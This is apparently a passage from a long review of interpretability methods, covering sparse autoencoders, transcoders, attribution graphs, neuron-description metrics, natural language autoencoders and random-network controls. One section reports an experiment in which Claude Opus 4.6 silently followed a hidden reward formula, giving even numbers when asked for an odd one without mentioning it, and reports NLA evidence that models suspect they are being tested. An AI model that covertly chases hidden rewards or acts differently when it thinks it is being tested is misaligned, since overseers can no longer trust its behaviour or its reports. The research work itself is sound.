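The spliced loss is calculated using only features that appeared in an earlier sample of text. The loss gap is the average size of the change in loss that the SAE causes. The missing-feature rate is how often a new text needs a feature outside the earlier sample, and Δ is the largest possible change in loss. The sampling allowance shrinks as the amount of test text increases.

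The certificate is informative if the limit is lower than the loss from giving every token the same probability. For Meta's language model Llama-3-8B, equal probabilities give a loss of 16.97 bits, while the model's own loss is about 5.3 bits. The last column below gives the limit with unlimited test data.

| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Spliced loss | Loss gap | Same top token as the original | Lowest possible limit |
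|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

No amount of data would be enough to certify the SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12 or 16. Their reconstructions are worse, and later layers also amplify the errors. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made much less difference.

The standard for passing is low. The SAE at layer 20 passes, although the spliced model's most likely token matches the original's only 36% of the time. Failing is also a little harder to interpret, because the formula counts the SAE's damage twice. At layer 4, it adds the gap of 10.42 to a spliced loss of 15.71 that already includes that gap. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal restrict "faithfulness" here to predictive behaviour, so an SAE with a "French legal text" feature could still get a certificate.

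### Which features affect the output?

Researchers often look for features that are active when a model shows some behaviour, then change those features to change the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that this search can pick the wrong features. Google's Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting a statistical method's top-ranked feature to zero barely changed this probability, but setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 0.403.

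Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, but they also prove that the problem is general. If two numbers in an activation are always equal, no statistic based only on activations and outputs can show which one the later layers use. The same problem arises with x1 and its copy x2 in rankings of input features.

Gradients can show this, because they measure how a network responds to changes that never occur in the data. Guo and colleagues tested this on four models. Among ablations that had some effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the effect would be positive or negative in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for linear probes. The probes did worse than a coin toss partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. They read only the last token, so they predicted no change for the many features that were active only on earlier tokens.

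Gradients are reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues raised features to five times their highest observed activation, most gradient-based predictions were badly wrong. They also say that a large effect doesn't show that a feature is the mechanism behind a behaviour.

### Copying a computation

Even a perfect list of features at every layer wouldn't show how the features in one layer produce those in the next. An SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear rule, so tracing its effects through an MLP layer is difficult. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) therefore replaces the MLP layer with a transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input. The transcoder is wider than the original layer, but only a few of its features are active at once.

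Learning the computation may also give better features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an SAE on a network whose features are known. The directions that the transcoder's features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, versus 0.465 for the SAE.

But Chris Olah of Anthropic argues in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), that transcoders can also be wrong in a way that SAEs can't. He says researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains, and a poor choice of features may make that description awkward but not false. A transcoder also implies how a layer turns its input into its output, and this can be false even if every output is right.

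A transcoder has to match the network after each layer, which limits how far it can go wrong. Similarly, we could tell bubble sort from selection sort by comparing their lists after each pass. But Olah's toy model shows that the mechanism can still be false within a single layer.

### A memory the network doesn't have

The toy network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. For each number x, it computes:

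|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If x is −0.7, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.7. Each number has its own pair of neurons and doesn't affect the others.

Olah trained transcoders on lists in which each entry was either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. They easily found the network's own two features for each number. Olah then made one list recur throughout the data: p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), with zeros everywhere after the third entry. Even when p made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

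p × ReLU(a(p·x) − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three entries of the input, and a and b are numbers that the transcoder learns. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. If a is 1 and b is 2, then on p the sum is 3, so the feature's value is 1 and it outputs p, which is correct. On (0.9, 0, 0, …), the sum is below 2, so the feature stays off.

The ordinary features for the first three numbers now have to output 0 on p, or the network's output would be too large. Olah found that they had rotated to do this. For example, the feature for x1 could become ReLU(x1 − 0.6x2 − 0.6x3), which is 0 on p but still gives the right answer when x1 is positive and x2 and x3 are 0.

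The transcoder gains from this because the network's own method needs three active features on p, while the datapoint feature does the job alone. It avoids the sparsity penalty for two features whenever p appears, so its average saving is roughly:

2 × penalty per active feature × share of the data that is p

Datapoint features form only when there is a sparsity penalty for them to reduce and the datapoint repeats often enough for that reduction to outweigh the errors that the rotated features cause on other inputs. Olah varied the strength of the penalty and the amount of repetition, and found that their product determines whether datapoint features form.

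The network and the transcoder give different answers on some unfamiliar inputs. Given (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0, …), the network returns the input unchanged. The transcoder returns (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0, …), because the input's sum is 2.4, so the datapoint feature's value is 0.4 and the rotated features are off. A datapoint feature would be correct if the network had memorised that datapoint, as language models probably do with some of their data. Here it is false, because the network processes p in the same way as any other input.

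### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. It can reveal the false feature even on p, where the transcoder's outputs match the network's. If we raise the first number in p from 1 to 1.1, the network's first three outputs become 1.1, 1 and 1. The transcoder's become 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1, because its datapoint feature responds to the sum.

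Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians:

penalty = sum of (network's entry − transcoder's entry)²

In our example, six entries for the first three numbers are 1 in the transcoder but should be 0, so the penalty on p is 6. Comparing every entry would take a lot of computation in a large model. Multiplying both tables by random vectors and comparing the results takes little, and it gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor.

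With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated. A transcoder could also match the Jacobian in an unintended way. A feature with large weights and a large b can have a steep slope while it is barely active, so it can correct the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Olah's sparsity penalty reduces this problem because it roughly counts active features, however weak they are.

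An exact match may not be desirable in real models. They seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a feature spread over ten neurons is active. Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response for that feature and nine weak ones for other features those neurons help represent. He thinks the weak responses are a side effect that a transcoder shouldn't copy. But the network does respond in those ways, so somebody has to decide how much of its response an explanation may ignore.

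Olah asks readers to treat all this as preliminary. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) have since studied 13 transcoders for real language models and found that many features closely copy a single neuron. In late layers, these copies often account for more than half of all feature activity, and they provide most of the match with the original Jacobian. The other features match it poorly and vary more between training runs.

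This doesn't prove that the other features are false. A copied neuron will have a similar slope to the original, while a feature spread over many neurons may match less well for the reason Olah gives. A second result, from Gemma 3 4B, is harder to explain away. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and added a small trained correction. This simplified model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model with transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was much higher. So some of what transcoders learn in order to reduce reconstruction error seems to make no difference to the model's behaviour.

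### Attribution graphs

Anthropic uses transcoders to trace how a language model answers a particular prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a cross-layer transcoder to replace all the model's MLP layers, and keep the original attention heads. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

This replacement model makes too many mistakes to study directly, because errors in one layer affect the next. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

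1. They run the original model and record where its attention heads attend and how it rescales its activations, then freeze both.
2. They add an error term at each layer and token position, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. They remove the parts with little influence on the answer.

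The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and its edges are the contributions between them. The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because the error terms make up any difference, so the match is not evidence that the mechanism is right.

The error terms are also unexplained, because they feed into later features but have no inputs in the graph. In one example, a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, and the model refused it. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

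Freezing attention also leaves unexplained why attention heads attend where they do. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly picked option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified B as correct, because that step depends on where the attention heads attend.

### From Dallas to Austin

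Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They grouped related features by hand and found two steps in the graph. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips "Texas".

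They then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

In the best-known test, researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The original model then answered "Sacramento".

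This is good evidence that something in the original model represents the state and affects which capital it names. The features belong to the transcoder, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the answer comes from the original model, so the check is partly independent of the transcoder. A transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear when the original model is tested.

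The test also has an advantage over distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction that makes a swap succeed. The transcoder wasn't trained to make this swap succeed, so it is less likely to have found a dormant pathway. The researchers still had some freedom to adjust the swap, though. They often have to push features well beyond their usual values to change an answer, and they typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect.

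Some of the confirmed effects were almost guaranteed. Suppose feature A activates B in the graph, and B activates C. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing A will weaken B nearly automatically, because the graph and the intervention use the same transcoder weights. Changes in C and in the model's answer are the real test. The model's answer of "Sacramento" is therefore more convincing evidence than the weakening of the "Texas" features.

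Even so, the test can't show that the model's own steps correspond to these groups of features, or that the graph includes every important route. More specific predictions also sometimes fail. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, and the model answered 98, which fits the idea that it was adding 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

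### Does the copy respond like the original?

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the replacement works in general. Most of their figures come from a small 18-layer model.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement model without error terms picks the same next token | 50% of prompts |
| Reconstruction error, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Reconstruction error, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 21.7% |
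| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity between the two models' responses to a change, one layer later | about 0.8 |

The prompts for the 50% figure exclude tokens that the original model predicts with high confidence, so the replacement would probably match the original more often on ordinary text.

The last two rows are the most relevant to mechanistic faithfulness. A rank correlation of 0.72 means that features with more influence in the graph usually have larger effects in the original model. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the responses diverged much further over the following layers. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error but were, if anything, slightly worse on this test. The divergence is a problem for any explanation with many steps, although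 Ameisen and colleagues are more confident in the pathways they tested.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how much of each graph the error terms leave unexplained. In one example, 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the words of the prompt, compared with 37% when each layer had its own transcoder. The diagrams people read are much smaller than the graphs behind them. The researchers deliberately don't test whether these diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary parts.

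Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. According to Neuronpedia, an online interpretability platform, other groups have since used the method to reproduce many of the findings on open models. These replications make a simple mistake less likely, but they also rely on transcoders and could share the original work's errors.

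### Skipped steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates a further weakness of cross-layer transcoders with another toy network. The network takes four true-or-false inputs. Its first layer checks whether exactly one of the first two is true, and does the same for the last two. Its second layer checks whether both answers are yes.

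A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features were active on any of them. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A graph built from its features would therefore show a one-step computation, although the network computes the answer in two steps.

The sparsity penalty encourages this, because making an active feature write to a second layer adds little to the penalty. If the feature writes equally strongly to both layers, the combined length of its output directions rises by a factor of only about 1.4 (the square root of 2), whereas a second active feature could double the penalty.

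There is indirect evidence of the same problem in real models. In the blog version of the paper, a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Separate transcoders for each layer didn't show this pattern. In cross-layer graphs for Gemma 2, nearly all the contributions to the answer came from the first two layers.

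In the Dallas graph, a transcoder that tends to skip steps is unlikely to have falsely added "Texas" as a step between "Dallas" and "Austin". The direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" is more doubtful, because a skipped step would look the same.

A commenter on the blog post wanted to see inputs on which the toy network and its copy give different outputs, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions in new situations. The researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs, because two circuits could multiply numbers in different ways and still give the same output for every input.

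## How can a written description be tested?

The "Dallas" and "Texas" features in an attribution graph are directions in a network's activations that people or language models have named. If a name is wrong, anyone who reads the graph will misunderstand the network, even if every connection is right. Researchers write descriptions like these for single neurons, learned features, and whole activations.

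### Predicting activations from a description

To describe a neuron, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. In 2023, Bills and others at OpenAI automated this for neurons in GPT-2 and introduced simulation scoring to check the results:

1. One language model reads texts that strongly activate the neuron and writes a description, such as "words about pets".
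2. Another language model reads the description and some other texts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly.

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an automated pipeline that writes and scores descriptions of these features.

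Simulation scoring doesn't depend on whether a description sounds convincing, which is an advantage over asking people. But a description can predict activations well by naming something that merely accompanies the real trigger. Šekrst and Geld point out that Bills and others acknowledged this problem, and that such a description may fail when the data change.

### What activates a neuron and what it does

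Simulation scoring also tests only half of what we might want to know about a neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, distinguish two functions that a description could summarise:

input side: input → neuron's activation

output side: neuron's activation → network's output, given all the other activations

A description can be right about what activates a neuron but wrong about how the neuron affects the output. For example, the tiny network from the debate over dormant pathways has a hidden layer that holds (x, 0, x). Suppose we describe its first neuron as "holds the input and passes it on to the output". The first part is exactly right, so simulation scoring would give the description a perfect 1, but the second part is false because the neuron is disconnected from the output. For the middle neuron, "raises the output when active" is true, but "active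 when the input is large" is false because its activation is always 0.

Similarly, GPT-2 Small's circuit for choosing a name contains name movers and negative name movers, which have opposite effects. A description of only what they attend to would be the same for both.

To test the output side, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the output. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the output side as important as the input side, and think an ideal explanation would cover both, perhaps with a separate description for each. Their study covers only the input side, as do most existing descriptions.

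### Too broad or too narrow

Researchers have scored input-side descriptions in many ways, often without justifying their choice. Oikarinen and colleagues fit 19 earlier studies into one framework. Each study compares a list of the neuron's activations on every input with a list of how strongly the described concept is present in each input. The second list can come from human raters, a labelled dataset or a model's guesses. A metric then turns the two lists into a score.

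The main example has six images, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active only on the three pets. Recall is the share of activating images that contain the concept. Precision is the share of images containing the concept that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both contain the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

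| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the description "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" on precision. In perhaps the most common test, people are shown the images that activate a neuron most and asked whether the description fits. This measures only recall, so it can miss that a description is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues know of no human study that used a metric without this kind of bias.

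They turn the example into two sanity checks, inspired by the randomisation tests for saliency maps. Both start from a correct description. The missing labels test deletes half of the concept's labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra labels test adds wrong labels at random until the number of labels doubles, as if the description were too broad. The score should fall in both cases. The table gives the share of real neurons, from vision and language models, for which the score fell.

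| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, as in simulation scoring | 87.8% | 60.3% |

A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, including a version with simulated neurons. Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Two gave mixed results, and eleven failed.

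Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the neuron and the description agree. If a neuron is active on one input in 1,000, a description that misses half of those inputs is still 99.95% accurate.

Simulation scoring uses correlation, which passes, but it fails because Bills and others took half of their sample from the most strongly activating texts and half at random. Suppose a neuron is active on the ten dogs in a set of 1,000 images, and "animal" fits those ten and ten others. Over all 1,000 images, "animal" has a correlation of 0.70 with the neuron. If we test it only on the ten dogs and ten random images, there is about a 90% chance that none of the random images will show an animal other than a dog, and the correlation will then be 1. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and others found that descriptions with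 very high simulation scores could have fairly low F1 scores. Researchers can keep this sampling if they correct for it when they calculate the score.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons whose meaning is already known, mostly in the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They measured how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, while recall scored 0.67 and the simulation-scoring version of correlation scored 0.66. Neurons in hidden layers may behave differently. Passing the sanity checks also doesn't make a metric good, since cosine similarity passes even though its score changes a lot with the neuron's average activation.

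### How much data is enough?

A good metric can still give a misleading score on a small or unusual set of inputs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on this error. Suppose we pick the best of N candidate descriptions using n inputs drawn at random from some population. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies:

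|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

Here "true" means over the whole population. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.023, so the candidate that scores best on the images is at most 0.046 less accurate than the true best.

For IoU, n counts only the images that activate the neuron or contain the concept. With 100 such images, the margin grows to 0.23. Accuracy has a much tighter guarantee, but it also failed both sanity checks, so for rare concepts even a precise estimate of accuracy is a poor measure of how well the description fits the neuron.

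Yan and colleagues also check whether a description is stable. They make 100 new datasets by drawing images from the original one with replacement and find the best description for each. They then give each neuron a set of possible descriptions, adding the most frequent ones until the set covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right concept, if that concept is among the candidates and its true score exceeds every other candidate's by some minimum amount. The calculation also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images, so an oddity in those images could affect every run.

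The assumption that the right concept is among the candidates is a strong one. Yan and colleagues begin with a hypothetical model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Doctors believe that one of its neurons represents cloudy areas in the lung, but it responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If nobody thought to include hospital markings among the candidates, "cloudy lung" could win every run, and more images would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong label.

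### From activations to English

Language models can also describe activations without seeing any examples of what triggers them. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe a sparse autoencoder feature from its direction alone. They criticise labels based on activating examples as superficial, but they train their model on such labels and score it by how often its descriptions agree with them. At best, its descriptions agreed with the labels for 56% of a broad sample of well-labelled features. The researchers acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish that a description is correct.

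Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can test a description without a correct one to compare it with. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from this text alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

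Training has two stages. Without some preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first have Claude read many pieces of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. In the second stage, the verbalizer tries out different texts and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor comes closer to the original activation. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it first learned. The measure of success is:

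variance recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The first stage usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach about 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

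### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that text can carry enough information to identify an activation without describing what the activation does. They imagine an NLA description in which a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and "is the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from those two words alone. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing that part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new wording changed the reconstruction.

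This distinction resembles the one between input-side and output-side descriptions. The part about "sorry" describes when the state is active, and the part about bad news describes its role in what the model does next. Šekrst and Geld offer the Dallas experiment as a contrast, since it could have refuted the label "Texas". An NLA's reconstruction score can't refute a claim about a state's role, because nobody checks the claim against the model's behaviour.

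Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that their reconstructors favour true claims. They deleted single claims from a description and found that removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim on a related subject also worsened it more than removing an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right subject and not truth. Both trends were noisy. All the claims were about the text the model was reading, so the experiment didn't test claims about the model's reasoning.

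### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used edits to an NLA's text to change the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally completes the couplet with a line that ends in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit.

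They then edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two activations, and the researchers added the difference between these to the model's real activation at the line break. This worked about half the time: the model ended its line in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

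So the word "rabbit" in the description corresponds to something that affects the rhyme, but this doesn't establish that the model was planning it. "Mouse" and "house" were both in the edited text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the edit may have made "mouse" more likely in general. The edit also changed only what the plan was about. To test whether the state is a plan, they would have to edit the part of the description that calls it one and predict a different effect. When they replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier researchers had found signs of planning.

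A second experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and again added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random change of the same kind. They conclude that the text captured a belief about the reward that came before the choice of number. However, the behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

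Šekrst and Geld accept that these states influence the output, but reply that the edited words pick out a different activation, and that only the model's behaviour after the change shows what this activation does. The state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to choose even numbers, and each could respond to the edit in the same way. I think they are right about the reconstruction score, but the experiments still show that we can use an NLA's text to make predictions about the model and test them. A description that passes such a test has the same kind of support as the "Texas" label, but only for the words the researchers edited.

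### False descriptions that reconstruct well

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tests more directly whether the reconstruction objective rewards true claims. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, starting one from Claude's ordinary guesses and the other from guesses Claude had deliberately made false. After training, they used another Claude model to judge how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text Qwen had processed.

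| Starting descriptions | Variance recovered | Claims true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one's claims were true about ten times as often as the other's. Training the ordinary NLA to improve reconstruction lowered its share of true claims from 21% to 7.6%. Šekrst and Geld worry about claims that nobody can easily check, but most of the ordinary NLA's claims were false even when they were about the input and could be checked.

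*How robust are natural language autoencoders* offers two possible reasons why false descriptions can still allow good reconstruction. The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word correctly, and the part of an NLA's text about the last word contributes most to reconstruction. The false claims may also vary systematically with the input, in a way that the reconstructor learns to use. For example, if every text about dogs produced a false claim about boats, the reconstructor could learn to treat "boats" as a sign of dogs.

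Training sometimes changed the starting descriptions. In another run, the researchers added a sentence to every description stating that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes carries no information and uses up limited space. So training can remove text that doesn't help reconstruction, but it creates little pressure to remove false text that does help.

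These NLAs were much worse than Anthropic's, and the researchers used only 20,000 documents. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's general theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Yet that NLA recovered less of the variance (0.61). The two NLAs were for different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that an NLA's claims are more likely to be true when it recovers more of the variance.

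### When there is nothing to check against

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves acknowledge that NLAs invent details, that the verbalizer can infer things that aren't in the activation, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They advise looking for themes that recur over several tokens and treating the text as a source of hypotheses to confirm with other methods.

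This has worked well in some cases. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's text suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for a cause and found training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this by showing that the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

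It is harder to confirm that a model secretly believes someone is testing it. Anthropic reports that NLA text suggested this belief on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe the belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect it. For example, they made test prompts more realistic, and the NLA's text then mentioned testing less often or equally often. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same result would occur if the model represented only how artificial a prompt looks and had no belief about being tested. They conclude that researchers lack an independent check in the cases where they most want to use NLAs.

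This conclusion is a little too strong, because Šekrst and Geld also propose a check that doesn't require anyone to observe the belief. Researchers would edit only the claim about a state's role, for example from "suspects a test" to "finds the prompt artificial", and rebuild the activation from each version. If the two activations are the same, researchers can't use the reconstruction score to choose between the descriptions. If they differ, researchers can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts. The check works only if the two descriptions predict different behaviour, and a model that suspects a test may often act like one that only finds the prompt artificial.

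## Do the tests single out one explanation?

A good test should reject an explanation when there is nothing to find, and it shouldn't accept two explanations that contradict each other. Both failures have occurred, and they aren't limited to a few methods. Some saliency maps hardly changed when every weight was random, and flexible alignment maps let a network count as implementing almost any algorithm.

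### A dead fish and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations, because it tested so many places that some passed by chance and didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same check to neural networks by running a full analysis on a system that certainly contains no relevant mechanism and seeing whether the analysis still produces an explanation.

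The main demonstration uses BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights, so it has learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and looked for correlations between these averages and whether the sentence was positive. Some correlations were statistically significant. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment with some success.

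Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe works because a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, and enough of this pattern survives averaging for the probe to learn from labelled examples that "awful" is a bad sign. BERT contributed only a way to tell words apart.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap and others (2025) trained them on transformers with random weights and found features that looked interpretable. If a random network gives the word "Texas" its own direction, an autoencoder can find that direction, and "active on the word Texas" will correctly describe when the feature is active. But the network has not learned to use the feature, for example to name the capital of Texas. Finding interpretable features is therefore weak evidence that training put them there.

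### How to build a control

The obvious remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a general procedure:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Make a number of control networks with the same architecture, but with the supposed mechanism destroyed.
3. Run the whole method again on each control, including any training or searching.
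4. Calculate p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (1 + number of controls).

If the trained network beats all of 20 controls, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the same model. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions.

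In a third experiment, probes used a small language model, Pythia-160M, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The controls kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer) and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the last random layer, and the trained model's final layers accounted for clearly more than that. So the later layers seem to add some geographic information, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

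A control can only test whether a result depends on the structure that the control destroys. Another control the researchers list is rotating all the activations at random. This would be useless for checking a linear probe, because the probe would learn the rotated direction and score the same. It would be a good control for a claim about single neurons, because rotation mixes them together.

The sentiment result shows only that a probe's accuracy isn't evidence that training created information about sentiment in BERT. BERT may still contain that information. If a trained network beats its controls, training affected the score, but the explanation could still be wrong, and the network might not use the information at all. The researchers go slightly too far when they write that no dead salmon can remain once the controls have fully random weights, because by their own formula, a method with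 nothing to find will still pass up to one time in 20.

### Passing an easy control

A control can also be too easy. Goodfire, an interpretability company, described a group of 18 neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B that seemed to concern *The Lion King*. When the researchers removed the group, the model answered "Simba" to a riddle whose answer is "Scar". As a control, they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, which made little difference.

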